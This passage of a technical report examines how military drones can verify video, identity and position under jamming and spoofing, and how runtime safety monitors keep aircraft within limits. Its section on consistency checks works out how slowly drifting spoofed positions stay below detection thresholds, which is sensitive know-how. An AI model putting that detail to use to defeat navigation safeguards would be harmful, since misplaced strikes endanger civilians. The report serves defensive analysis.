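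A signature alone does not show when the camera took the picture. An enemy who recorded yesterday's signed video of an empty road could replay it today while a column drives along it. To prevent this, the drone can include a running number and the time in each signed frame, and the station can reject anything old or repeated. Many drones set their clocks from satellites, though, so a single spoofer could falsify both the position and the time. Alternatively, the station can send a new random number for the drone to sign with its next frame, which an old recording cannot contain. This method needs a working link in both directions, which jamming may prevent.

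All these checks fail if the enemy can use the secret key. A protected chip can sign data without releasing the key, but someone who recovers a crashed drone may still be able to make the chip sign false data. Each drone therefore needs its own key, which headquarters can cancel when the drone is lost. Under jamming, the crew may not learn of the loss for some time, and other units may not receive the cancellation.

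The number of keys on board also affects security and workload. General Dynamics Mission Systems' *KIV-78*, a product page for an IFF encryption unit, advertises storage for up to three months of encrypted keys. Crews can remove the unit, which leaves the rest of the equipment unclassified. A three-month supply saves work at a remote airfield, but one day's keys would be safer for a drone that may crash behind enemy lines.

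Device attestation is meant to detect tampering with the drone's software. At start-up, a protected chip records a hash of each program. When the ground station sends a random number, the chip signs that number together with the recorded hashes, and the station compares the hashes with an approved list. This check may miss an attacker who breaks in after start-up, since the hashes may not change, and it cannot detect physical problems such as mud on the lens.

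No public field trial appears to have tested signed video or device attestation on military drones under jamming. The cryptography is well understood, but little is known about how it affects the number of usable video frames in combat.

### How IFF works

IFF also uses a challenge, but sends it to other aircraft. An interrogator on a ship, aircraft or missile battery transmits a coded radio question. A friendly aircraft's transponder checks the code and sends a coded reply. The interrogator then uses the reply's direction and timing to match it to an object on the radar screen.

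DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF* describes the version of identification friend or foe (IFF) that NATO forces have been adopting, which encrypts both the question and the reply. Transponders delay their replies by a random interval so that replies from aircraft close together do not overlap. Just before firing, a crew can send a "lethal interrogation", which a friendly transponder answers even when it is on standby.

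A valid reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is weak evidence that it is hostile. Suppose an area contains 80 friendly, 10 civilian and 10 enemy aircraft. If 95 per cent of the friendly aircraft reply and none of the others do, 4 friendly aircraft and all 20 others are silent. Only 10 of these 24 silent aircraft, or 42 per cent, are enemies.

American and allied forces tested the system off the US East Coast in June 2013 and flew 272 of 294 planned sorties. Equipment from many types of aircraft worked together, but DOT&E found that neither the Army's Patriot nor the Navy's Aegis air-defence system could make full use of the lethal interrogation. Aegis could not join the test on time because the published instructions for starting its interrogator were wrong. Some command systems could not pass identifications to others over a shared data link because they used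 different versions of the message standard. These results are too old to describe present performance, but they show that secure codes are not enough if the procedures and data links around them fail. An IFF failure also preceded the American cruiser USS Gettysburg's attack on friendly jets in 2024.

Small drones have little room for such equipment. Armistead (2018), in *Miniature Cryptographic Appliqué for Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Transponders*, listed a transponder with built-in encryption that weighed ten ounces (about 280 grams), almost a fifth of the payload of a drone that can carry 1.5 kilograms. Other encryption units on the list weighed up to a kilogram.

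Both sides in Ukraine have nevertheless worked on friend-or-foe identification for drones. Odessa Journal's *‘Aerorozvidka’ and Cossack Labs unveil UA droneID to identify friend-or-foe* describes a Ukrainian system, launched in 2023, that helps troops recognise their own drones and coordinate flights. Khomenko, in *Russia Integrates Identification Friend-or-Foe Technology Into Battlefield Drones*, reports that a Russian state company was testing a system with a claimed range of 100 kilometres. Neither account gives an error rate. Because these systems identify only drones, they would not help the imagined drone's crew determine whether a lorry belongs to a farmer.

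### Why a correctly signed picture can mislead

The signed frame of the gun could pass every cryptographic check and still lead to an unintended engagement. The gun might be a decoy. An ambulance might be parked behind it, outside the camera's view. An enemy with a captured drone might have pointed its camera at a screen showing a false scene, and the chip would still sign the recording.

The position attached to a picture is a more common weakness. If spoofing has shifted the drone's calculated position by 300 metres, the drone attaches the wrong coordinates to a genuine picture and signs both. The signature proves that the drone reported those coordinates, but not that they are right. If a commander sends them to an artillery battery, its shells may hit a house 300 metres from the target.

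A green tick marked "verified" could lead operators to trust the data too much, since people in the experiments over-relied on advisers they believed to be skilled. A more useful display would list the result of each check separately, for example "signed by drone 14, 0.4 seconds old, position unconfirmed".

### Authenticated satellite navigation

A satellite receiver needs navigation data and a ranging code from each satellite. The navigation data give the satellite's orbit and clock error. The ranging code is a rapid pattern whose arrival time gives the distance to the satellite. With at least four distances, the receiver can calculate its position and correct its own clock. An error of one microsecond in an arrival time changes the measured distance by 300 metres.

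*First Galileo SAS Authenticated Time Solution* (Galan-Figueras, Fernandez-Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) explains that an attacker can imitate older civilian satellite navigation signals because both their data and their code are largely predictable. Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, was the first to authenticate its civilian navigation data. Its authentication service, Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), became operational on 24 July 2025.

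Under OSNMA, a satellite broadcasts its navigation data with short tags computed from a secret key, and reveals the key in the next 30-second block. The receiver checks that the key is genuine by using a one-way calculation to link it to a root key whose signature it has verified. It then recomputes the tags and compares them with those it received earlier. A spoofer does not know the key when the tags are due, so he cannot make valid tags for false data.

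Once the key is public, anyone can forge tags with it, so the receiver needs a clock it can trust to reject tags that arrive late. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)* permits a clock error of between 30 and 300 seconds, depending on the mode. A drone that sets its clock from a secure source before launch can easily stay within this limit, since a cheap quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by less than a tenth of a second in an hour. But if the drone resets its clock in flight from a spoofed signal, it could accept forged tags.

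Authentication also takes time. Galan, Fernandez-Hernandez and colleagues (2024) report in *Improving Galileo OSNMA Time To First Authenticated Fix* that receivers already holding the root key took around 100 seconds to get a first authenticated position under ideal conditions. Better processing cut the average to 69 seconds under open sky, and 44 seconds at best. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers about 1.4 kilometres in 69 seconds, so it should get an authenticated fix before take-off.

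A drone that accepted only authenticated data would sometimes have too few satellites to calculate its position. In ten-hour simulations, *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (2026) found at least four authenticated satellites about 96 per cent of the time, which leaves more than 20 minutes of each run with fewer than four. Trees, buildings and jamming would increase that time.

Galileo's OSNMA service lets a receiver identify navigation data that lack authentication. Its operator, the European GNSS Service Centre, says in *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) that the service neither prevents spoofing nor protects against jamming. An attacker can still falsify the distances a receiver measures to the satellites by recording genuine signals and rebroadcasting them with a delay. The delay changes the signals' arrival times but leaves their orbit data and authentication tags intact.

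Galileo's Signal Authentication Service (SAS) is meant to protect the ranging code as well. Satellites encrypt the code on one of their signals, so nobody outside the system can predict it. Before the mission, a receiver downloads short sections of the code, locked with keys that OSNMA will reveal later. In flight it records the radio signal, waits for the key, unlocks the matching section and looks for it in the recording. If the section is there, its position gives an authenticated distance.

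So far this method can check only time, not position. In recordings that Galan-Figueras and colleagues made between June and August 2026, only two satellites offered the service, and at most one was in view at a time. The distance to one satellite is enough to set a clock at a known location, but a drone needs four distances to work out its position. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* describes a plan to extend the encryption to nearly all Galileo satellites in 2026. Even then, a result will arrive at least ten seconds late and only once every 30 seconds. The imagined drone flies 200 metres in ten seconds and 600 metres in 30, so it would need its motion sensors to track its position in the meantime.

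Military GPS signals have long carried encrypted ranging codes. An enemy without the keys cannot generate these codes in advance, but can still jam the signals or rebroadcast delayed copies. Each receiver must hold secret keys, which is a reasonable burden for a fighter jet. For thousands of drones that crash in enemy territory, an army must either protect the keys in every drone or rely on civilian signals.

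### Interference around the Baltic

Spoofing already affects large parts of Europe. Inside GNSS's *Galileo Leads the Way in GNSS Spoofing Protection with OSNMA* (2025) reported that a growing number of users had daily position errors of hundreds of kilometres, often without realising it, particularly around the Baltic Sea, the Black Sea and parts of the Middle East. (GNSS, for global navigation satellite system, is the general term for GPS, Galileo and similar systems.)

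In May 2026 a Lithuanian official said Russia had increased the number of its spoofing antennas in Kaliningrad, its territory on the Baltic coast, from 3 in early 2025 to 36, and that they could reach up to 450 kilometres. Russia denies interfering with satellite signals, according to Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026).

In *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO*, Livingstone (2026) links this spoofing to Ukrainian strike drones that strayed into NATO countries on their way to Russian targets. One exploded at a Latvian oil depot on 7 May, and a Romanian F-16 shot down another over Estonia on 19 May. If this explanation is right, the explosion at the depot was an unintended engagement caused by false position data.

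The 450-kilometre figure probably does not apply to low-flying drones. Satellite navigation signals travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth limits the range of a ground transmitter to roughly

4.1 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂) kilometres,

where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the heights of the transmitter and receiver in metres. A transmitter on a 50-metre mast can reach an airliner at 10,000 metres from about 440 kilometres away, but a drone at 100 metres from only about 70. Estonia is more than 250 kilometres from Kaliningrad. A low-flying drone that strayed there must have met false signals earlier in its flight, met them from another transmitter, or gone off course for a different reason.

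Interference continued into the autumn. Militarnyi's *From the Baltic to the Black Sea* (2026) reports jamming and spoofing from Kaliningrad on 4 November that affected the flight paths of Ukrainian attack drones. Katola's *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (2026) describes a map for 22 November with areas over the Baltic where more than 10 per cent of aircraft had trouble with GPS. A Finnish airliner had to break off its approach to Kuopio and then landed from another direction.

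The source of one November wave of interference over Stockholm is disputed. A Danish naval officer pointed mostly to Russia, while an analyst traced it to a ship with its tracking device switched off. Both could be right, since the ship might be Russian. Maps of this kind record problems on aircraft in flight, usually far above any drone. They are therefore better evidence that interference occurred than of who caused it or what a drone near the ground would have received.

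### Consistency checks and slow drift

A receiver without authentication can still compare its satellite position with other evidence. The navigation program predicts the drone's position from its last estimate and the motion sensors, then measures the gap between that prediction and the satellite position. The usual test score is

(measured value − predicted value)² / expected variance of the gap,

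where the variance is the square of the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 20 metres and the gap is 60 metres, the score is 60²/20², or 9. With normally distributed errors, an honest sensor scores below 3.84 in 95 per cent of checks, so the program rejects this position.

An attacker can keep the score below the limit by moving the false position gradually. Suppose it moves 10 metres at each step, and the program accepts each new position and predicts the next one from it. Every gap is then 10 metres and every score is 10²/20², or 0.25. After 30 steps the drone is 300 metres off course, and the program has raised no alarm.

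Most navigation programs correct their estimate by only a fraction *k* of the gap between it and a new measurement. In this example, the gap settles at 10/*k* metres. With *k* at 0.5, the gap grows to 20 metres and the score to 1, which still passes. With *k* at 0.1, the gap would grow to 100 metres and the score to 25, which would fail the check. Good motion sensors make slow spoofing harder because they allow a small *k*. A drone with cheap sensors is easier to steer off course because it needs frequent, large corrections.

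The program can also add up evidence over time, since ordinary errors tend to cancel out and leave any gap that always points the same way. If errors are independent, the average of *n* gaps has a variance *n* times smaller than that of a single gap, so a steady gap of 10 metres scores 0.25 × *n*. The score exceeds 3.84 at the 16th step, when the false position is 160 metres off. In practice, reflections from buildings can push a genuine position in one direction for minutes at a time, which makes the errors dependent and causes false alarms.

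In *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, Park and Yoo (2026) simulated a slow attack on eight drones running ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot. A false drift of 20 centimetres per second carried all eight about 10 metres off course. In 20 runs, none of the autopilot's built-in alarms went off on any drone.

Comparing the distances between the drones did not help either, because the whole formation shifted together, leaving those distances unchanged. A detector based on this comparison flagged only 1 of 60 attacks, which is below its own false-alarm rate. A separate program, run after the flights, analysed the full sequence of gaps and caught every attack, even those at 2 centimetres per second, but it also raised one false alarm in ten normal flights. The drones' data therefore contained evidence of the attacks that the built-in alarms were too coarse to catch.

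An alarm does not tell the swarm where it is. For that, some drones need a position reference that does not depend on satellites, such as a camera that recognises known landmarks. When four of the eight had one, Park and Yoo's method recovered the true positions of the other four with a median error of 0.39 metres. The reference can drift as well, and slow spoofing can hide behind that drift. Park and Yoo calculate that their detector cannot notice an attack slower than

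2*γ* / (1 − *s*),

where *γ* is the reference's worst drift rate and *s* is the share of the flight that passes before the attack starts. If *γ* is 1 centimetre per second and the attack starts a quarter of the way through, the limit is 2.7 centimetres per second, or about 4 once measurement noise is included. Just below that rate, an attacker gains only 2.4 metres in a minute.

Spreading the drones out may also make spoofing easier to detect, for a different reason. A spoofing transmitter is much closer to the swarm than a satellite is, so its signals reach the drones with slightly wrong differences in timing. In another simulation, reported in *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026), the evidence of spoofing was about 123 times stronger for a 300-metre swarm than for a 90-metre one. Both results need to be confirmed with real radio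 signals, which reflect off buildings and the drones themselves.

### Voting among sensors

With three or more position estimates, a computer can use the middle value, which is a form of voting. Suppose the motion sensors put the drone 12 metres east of its route, the camera 5 metres and a spoofed satellite receiver 300 metres. The computer uses 12 metres and discards the false satellite reading. If the designer replaces the motion sensors with a second satellite receiver, spoofing makes two of the three estimates wrong, and the computer discards the camera's correct one.

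A vote therefore works only if most of the sources are uncompromised. In Park and Yoo's simulations, the swarm's position error rose from 0.31 metres when an attacker controlled a quarter of the independent references to 2.27 metres when the attacker controlled half.

Field trials show that apparently separate sensors can fail together. *Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management* (2025) explains that researchers have few real recordings of interference because the law generally forbids people to broadcast it. The main exception is Jammertest, a yearly exercise on the Norwegian island of Andøya in which organisers deliberately jam and spoof satellite signals. *Guardian Positioning System (GPS) for Location Based Services* (2025) reports that in 2024 an attack on a single satellite system could also disable the others, because the strong signal affected the antenna's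 amplification. The timing of mobile-phone base stations and the databases that locate phones from nearby networks also failed. A device that compared GPS, Galileo and the phone network might therefore have had no reliable source.

At the same event, engineers from the Norwegian Metrology Service strengthened a false signal over about 40 minutes. According to TechSpot's *Norway spent 40 minutes convincing a helicopter's GPS it was flying* (2026), the test site's position on a map display gradually moved into the Norwegian Sea. To measure the timing error, the engineers compared a clock that used the spoofed signal with a reference clock connected by fibre-optic cable to a receiver outside the test area. The comparison worked because the interference could not reach that receiver, but few drones have such a reference.

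Telling jamming from spoofing is also difficult. Monitors usually compare the total received power with the clarity of the satellite signals. Jamming raises the power and reduces the clarity, while spoofing can raise the power without the same loss of clarity. In *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025), low-cost receivers at Jammertest detected jamming, but some mistook jamming built from satellite code patterns for spoofing. Comparing several receivers could expose such mistakes, but a drone crew would have to do this over the radio link, which may be under attack too.

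### Matching the camera picture to the ground

Satellite receivers share many weaknesses, so a camera is often the best independent check on position. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says its medium-range strike drones compare roads, rivers and the shape of the land with stored satellite images, but it gives no error figures (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*).

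In a simple version, the program uses the drone's height and heading to scale and rotate the camera picture to match the stored map's scale and orientation. It then slides the picture across the part of the map where the drone might be and calculates how well it matches at each point. A single sharp peak in the match score gives the position. Several similar peaks mean the program cannot distinguish between places that look alike, such as neighbouring square fields.

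The search area depends on how far the drone may have drifted. After five minutes on poor motion sensors, the error reaches 450 metres, and the program has to search a square 900 metres wide. After one minute, the error is 18 metres and the square is 36 metres wide, which is 625 times smaller in area. Frequent matching therefore saves computing power and reduces the chance of a false match.

Fresh snow hides field boundaries and minor roads, so the camera picture may match nothing or the wrong place. Open water has no fixed features. At night an ordinary camera sees little, and a thermal camera's picture differs from a daylight map because warm roads can look bright and cold ones dark. Shelling, floods and harvests change the ground. The program should withhold a position when the best match is poor, but it may still report the wrong position if the picture closely matches another village.

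A competition in Germany tested several such systems by having drones follow a nine-kilometre course below 25 metres without satellite navigation. Werner, Čapek and colleagues (2025), in *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients*, report that only three of nine teams flew autonomously for more than 100 metres. Some teams matched camera pictures to satellite images, which was highly unreliable because walls and treetops look very different from such a low height than they do in satellite images.

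Werner's team won the competition with a drone that used a laser scanner to measure the heights of nearby trees and buildings, then matched the edges of these objects to a stored height map. On six competition flights of about 0.9 to 1.4 kilometres, the typical position error was 6 to 11 metres, compared with 8 to 53 metres when the drone relied only on its camera, motion sensors and compass. Matching helped most in a forest, where it cut the error from 53 metres to 7. On two flights the uncorrected position was slightly more accurate, and over open fields the system had little to match.

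Accurate satellite positions were not available during the competition, so the team reconstructed the true routes from recordings. Flights of more than a kilometre ended because of battery or hardware problems, and none covered the whole course. The compass was wrong by up to 30 degrees in places, probably because of steel in the concrete. An uncorrected 30-degree error would put a drone 500 metres to one side of its intended route after one kilometre.

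The method does not transfer easily to a cheap attack drone. The winning aircraft carried a laser scanner and a small desktop computer, and it flew at only one or two metres per second. No enemy was trying to alter its surroundings.

### When a check fails

After a failed check, the drone can continue, degrade (carry on with fewer functions or less freedom) or abort. If it aborted at the first failure, false alarms would end about 95 per cent of missions with 60 checks, assuming that a sensor with no fault or interference exceeds the 3.84 limit in 5 per cent of independent checks. Requiring three failures in a row reduces this to about 0.7 per cent, but the drone then takes three steps to respond to a sudden false position. An enemy who knows the rule can also send crude false signals to make the drones turn back.

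When navigation data is doubtful, the best response is often to keep operating with reduced functions. The imagined drone could ignore its satellite receiver, rely on its camera and motion sensors, and report a larger possible error in its position. It could keep sending pictures but stop supplying coordinates to other weapons. The crew could still approve an attack on a gun they can see and recognise, provided no protected site lies within the possible error. If the drone's position may be wrong by 200 metres and a clinic is 150 metres from the gun's reported position, the crew cannot tell from the map which side of the clinic the drone is on.

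Crews should respond differently to a failed signature than to a failed position check. A few missing or damaged frames probably mean a weak link, and the pilot may still use the video to steer. A valid signature from a drone that has already crashed means that someone else controls its key, and the crew should discard everything from that source.

A force that adopts authenticated signals gradually will have some older receivers and transponders that cannot use them, so it may let all its systems fall back on unauthenticated signals. The enemy can then jam the authenticated signals and spoof the others. To guard against this, a drone that loses authentication should treat ordinary satellite positions as suspect and limit what it does accordingly. Some flights that could have succeeded would then fail, especially where hills or buildings block the authenticated satellites.

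A drone that aborts its mission needs a safe place to go, and it may be unable to find one if it does not know its position. A strike drone that turns back on a false course could fly over a city or a neutral country. Planners can reduce this risk before launch by setting a heading that leads away from populated areas, a maximum flight time and a rule for disarming the charge. These measures depend on the compass, the clock and the fuse, so testers need to check that a satellite spoofer cannot disrupt all three at once.

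## Proofs and flight trials of automatic safety checks

When nobody can reach a drone by radio, a rule such as a maximum flight time protects people only if software on board enforces it. This software is called a runtime monitor. Because the monitor is simple, engineers can sometimes prove that it will keep an aircraft within set limits whatever commands the more complex onboard software gives, and test pilots have flown aircraft with several such monitors. This evidence is better than any for target recognition, but it mostly concerns where an aircraft goes rather than what it attacks.

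### How a runtime monitor works

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes control software divided into two parts. A primary controller, which can be a neural network or a human pilot, proposes an action such as a steeper bank. A checker then uses a simple model of the aircraft's motion to predict where the action would lead. If the prediction is acceptable, the action goes ahead unchanged; otherwise, a backup controller takes over with a manoeuvre that engineers have analysed beforehand, such as a level turn away from a boundary.

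The checker has to confirm both that the aircraft is inside its limits now and that it can stay there. Suppose a four-rotor drone flies at 20 metres per second towards a boundary 30 metres away and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs *v*²/(2*a*), or 40 metres, to stop, so it can no longer avoid crossing the boundary, even though it is still inside its limits.

To exclude such cases, engineers define three sets of states, where a state *x* includes position, speed and heading:

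- *A* contains every state that obeys the limits.
- *B* contains states inside *A* where the backup can keep the aircraft indefinitely, such as hovering well inside the boundary.
- *S* contains every state from which the backup manoeuvre stays within *A* and reaches *B* within a fixed time.

The checker accepts a proposed action *u* only if the path to the next state stays within *A* and

*F*(*x*, *u*) ∈ *S*,

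where *F*(*x*, *u*) is the predicted next state.

The proof works one step at a time. If the aircraft starts in *S*, an accepted action takes it to another state in *S*. If the checker rejects the action, the backup follows a path that stays within *A* and ends in *B*. Either way the aircraft obeys the limits and can still recover at the next step.

This proof does not depend on how the primary controller works, so developers can retrain a neural network without repeating it. That is a large advantage over testing, which must be repeated for each new version. However, Hobbs and colleagues warn that developers still need some confidence in the primary controller even with a monitor in place. A drone that keeps triggering its backup will stay within its boundary but fail to complete its mission.

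Engineers normally have to verify the backup before flight. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proved that checks during operation can replace that step. In one case study, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16 fighters even though the controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands.

A safety proof may not hold if it ignores an aircraft's physical limits. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) proved that a controller could keep an aircraft clear of other aircraft and behind a boundary at the same time. The proof assumes no limit on how hard the aircraft can turn or accelerate. Capping the commands at what a real aircraft can do would invalidate the proof, so they tuned the controller until its commands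 stayed reasonable in simulation.

### A geofence in numbers

A geofence is a boundary on the map that an aircraft must not cross. Most winged drones cannot stop in the air, so the backup has to turn them away. In a level turn at speed *V* and bank angle *φ*, the turning radius is

*R* = *V*²/(*g* tan *φ*),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. A drone heading straight at the fence also covers some distance before the turn begins, and its measured position may be wrong. If the reaction time is *t* and the allowance for position error is *e*, the backup has to take over at a distance of at least

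*Vt* + *R* + *e*.

Suppose a strike drone flies at 50 metres per second, takes two seconds to react and banks at 45 degrees. It travels 100 metres before turning and needs another 255 metres to turn parallel to the fence. With 50 metres added for position error, the backup must take control at least 405 metres from the fence. Doubling the speed raises this to about 1,270 metres, because the turning radius grows with the square of the speed.

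The formula does not include wind. A 15-metre-per-second tailwind would carry the first drone about 160 metres further before it stopped approaching the fence. Even if its position were known exactly, the drone would overshoot the boundary by about 110 metres unless the designer had allowed for wind separately.

### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which prevents crewed F-16s from flying into the ground, has the best public record of any runtime monitor. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

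Hobbs and colleagues describe one such recovery over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered him by radio three times to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

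Since September 2014 the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots on its *Auto GCAS* page, probably because the two totals date from different times. DefenceTalk reported a forecast, made before the system entered service, that it would save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the remaining life of the F-16.

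These interventions are unusually convincing because the pilot was unconscious in a steep dive, so the correction was almost certainly necessary. In two other cases that Popular Science describes, the system engaged at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground, and the pilots regained consciousness only during the pull-up.

Failures are less well documented. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths caused by flying into terrain, but does not report how many crashes it failed to prevent. There also appears to be no public count of nuisance activations, in which the system takes control unnecessarily. Hobbs and colleagues list freedom from such activations among the properties a monitor should have.

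The missing count of needless interventions matters because real emergencies are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an F-16 needs rescuing once in 50,000 flight hours and the system intervenes needlessly once in 5,000. Ten of every 11 activations would then be unnecessary, and pilots who regularly fly low might switch the system off. Designers can reduce the problem by making the system intervene as late as possible, but this leaves less room for errors in the terrain map or the aircraft's position. In the first save, during a strafing attack, the programme manager told Air Force Magazine that the system engaged "at the very last possible second".

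Auto GCAS also has an easier task than a monitor on an attack drone, because mountains do not move or jam receivers.

### Learned controllers on the X-62A

The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force modified so that experimental software can fly it. In 2023, as part of a DARPA programme, it flew the first dogfights between a jet controlled by machine-learning software and a crewed fighter. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

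Safety pilots on board could disconnect the software but never had to during the dogfights. They also had not needed to take control in the earlier flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The results of the dogfights are classified, so the public evidence covers flight safety but not combat success.

Even if the 21 flights had been independent trials of identical software, a record with no takeovers would show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that a pilot would need to take over on at most about 13 per cent of flights. The software changed repeatedly, which weakens the evidence further. The flights do show that engineers could revise learned controllers quickly and fly them close to another aircraft without an accident, while a pilot stood ready to intervene.

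The preparation also exposed a gap in the rules, which matters because a monitor can enforce only the limits that someone has specified. The learned controllers consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but those simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe. Engineers added one before the live dogfights.

A mathematically designed monitor flew on the same aircraft in September 2024. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a system that mixes the pilot's commands with those of a backup:

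actual command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup command.

The backup was a level 180-degree turn. *λ* is close to 0 when the aircraft is well inside its limits and rises towards 1 as it approaches them. This gradual mixture lets the pilot keep some control near a limit, whereas a simple switch would take it away completely.

A pilot aboard deliberately tried to break the limits, including several times in one ten-minute test. The team completed all 14 test points over five flights, and the aircraft never crossed the geofence, even when the pilot rolled hard towards it.

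The flights also revealed some faults:

- The measured load on the aircraft went beyond its limit by fractions of a *g*, because the real controls responded less simply than the model assumed.
- The aircraft bounced gently up and down near the altitude limits as control shifted between the pilot and the backup.
- The system began to intervene relatively far from the altitude floor, which restricted the pilot more than necessary.

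Stronger intervention could reduce the bouncing but would leave the pilot with less control.

All 14 tests used a human pilot as the primary controller. The proof applies equally to a neural network, but a network may behave near a limit in ways that no pilot tried. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, combined learned controllers with a monitor in flight, but on small drones standing in for spacecraft.

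In *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an Air Force test pilot points out a larger gap. The X-62A does not integrate real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. Its flights are therefore good evidence about controlling a jet, but very weak evidence about doing so under jamming or deception.

### Uncrewed combat aircraft

The US Air Force is testing two uncrewed jets, the General Atomics YFQ-42A and the Anduril YFQ-44A. Both will fly beside crewed fighters and take directions from the fighters' pilots, but neither has anyone aboard to take over from the software.

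The YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025. The YFQ-44A followed in October with a flight its maker described as semi-autonomous (Losey, 2025, *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests*).

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. A review by General Atomics and the Air Force found that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to the company's *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). Flights resumed on 21 May with corrected software. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*, the autopilot handles basic flying and is separate from the mission software, or "AI pilot", that chooses manoeuvres. The accident is therefore not evidence against the AI pilot, but it illustrates a danger for runtime monitors. A monitor that used the same wrong weight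 would also mispredict the aircraft's path and might approve a command that causes a crash.

Later tests involved more aircraft and closer cooperation with pilots. *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) reported that an F-22 took tactical control of a YFQ-44A in the air. In November 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that Shield AI software had flown uncrewed jets in formation and carried out tactics for fighting beyond visual range. The YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A were due to join crewed fighters in Emerald Flag, their first large exercise, according to *Τα μη επανδρωμένα μαχητικά YFQ-42A και YFQ-44A της USAF* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026).

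Both types have also fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target, the YFQ-42A from its internal weapons bay (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). Such a shot tests whether the missile leaves the aircraft safely and whether the aircraft carries out the operator's commands, but it cannot test whether the sensors would mistake an airliner for a bomber. The announcements describe milestones and give no failure rates.

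The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that only a human operator may decide to release a weapon, and that the operator keeps control of the aircraft "at all times". It also quotes a general who says the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence autonomously within limits set by the pilot. The two statements are compatible if the operator approves the shot and software performs the steps. But the operator can keep control at all times only if the link to the aircraft always works, and no public account of these tests appears to describe what the aircraft do when it fails.

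### After a lost link

A drone that loses its link can return, loiter, abort or continue. Designers have to choose the response before launch.

| Response | What the drone needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Return | A reliable position and enough fuel or battery | Leading the enemy to the crew, or provoking friendly air defences |
| Loiter | Fuel, and airspace free of obstacles and other aircraft | Enemy fire, with the decision only postponed |
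| Abort (disarm and come down) | A working fuse and an empty place to land or crash | A live charge on the ground, or capture of the drone |
| Continue | A target that is still valid | Nobody can call off the attack if civilians arrive |

Hobbs and colleagues give safe loiter circles as an example of a backup for fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop in the air. A circle is safe only while the fuel or battery charge lasts, so the monitor has to treat the remaining energy as part of the aircraft's state. Suppose a reusable drone is 10 kilometres from home, flies at 20 metres per second and has 12 minutes of battery left. The flight home takes more than eight minutes, so the drone can loiter for less than four.

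The drone should not react to every brief interruption. If the lengths of ordinary dropouts follow an exponential distribution with an average of two seconds, a ten-second wait would filter out all but about 0.7 per cent of them. But the drone would fly another 200 metres before responding, which would use up most of a short final approach.

Designers also have to decide what happens when the link comes back. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish a latched monitor, which stays in backup mode until it meets a release condition, from an unlatched one, which returns control as soon as the aircraft is safe again. If the link kept dropping and returning, an attack drone with an unlatched monitor could alternate between approaching its target and turning away. A latched monitor that required fresh human approval would prevent this, although the drone would fail to complete some attacks.

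The best response changes during a mission. A drone that has not yet received a target has no good reason to continue towards an attack. Once a commander has approved an attack on a particular gun in an empty field, continuing for five seconds may be safer than dropping a live charge short of it, but continuing for five minutes is much harder to justify because people and vehicles can move into the area. A sensible design would therefore give each approval a short time limit and make the drone abort when it expires.

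### Rules that software can and cannot check exactly

A geofence rule is easy to write because software can calculate the distance to the boundary from the drone's position. But describing and checking a boundary that involves many quantities at once is a significant challenge, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025).

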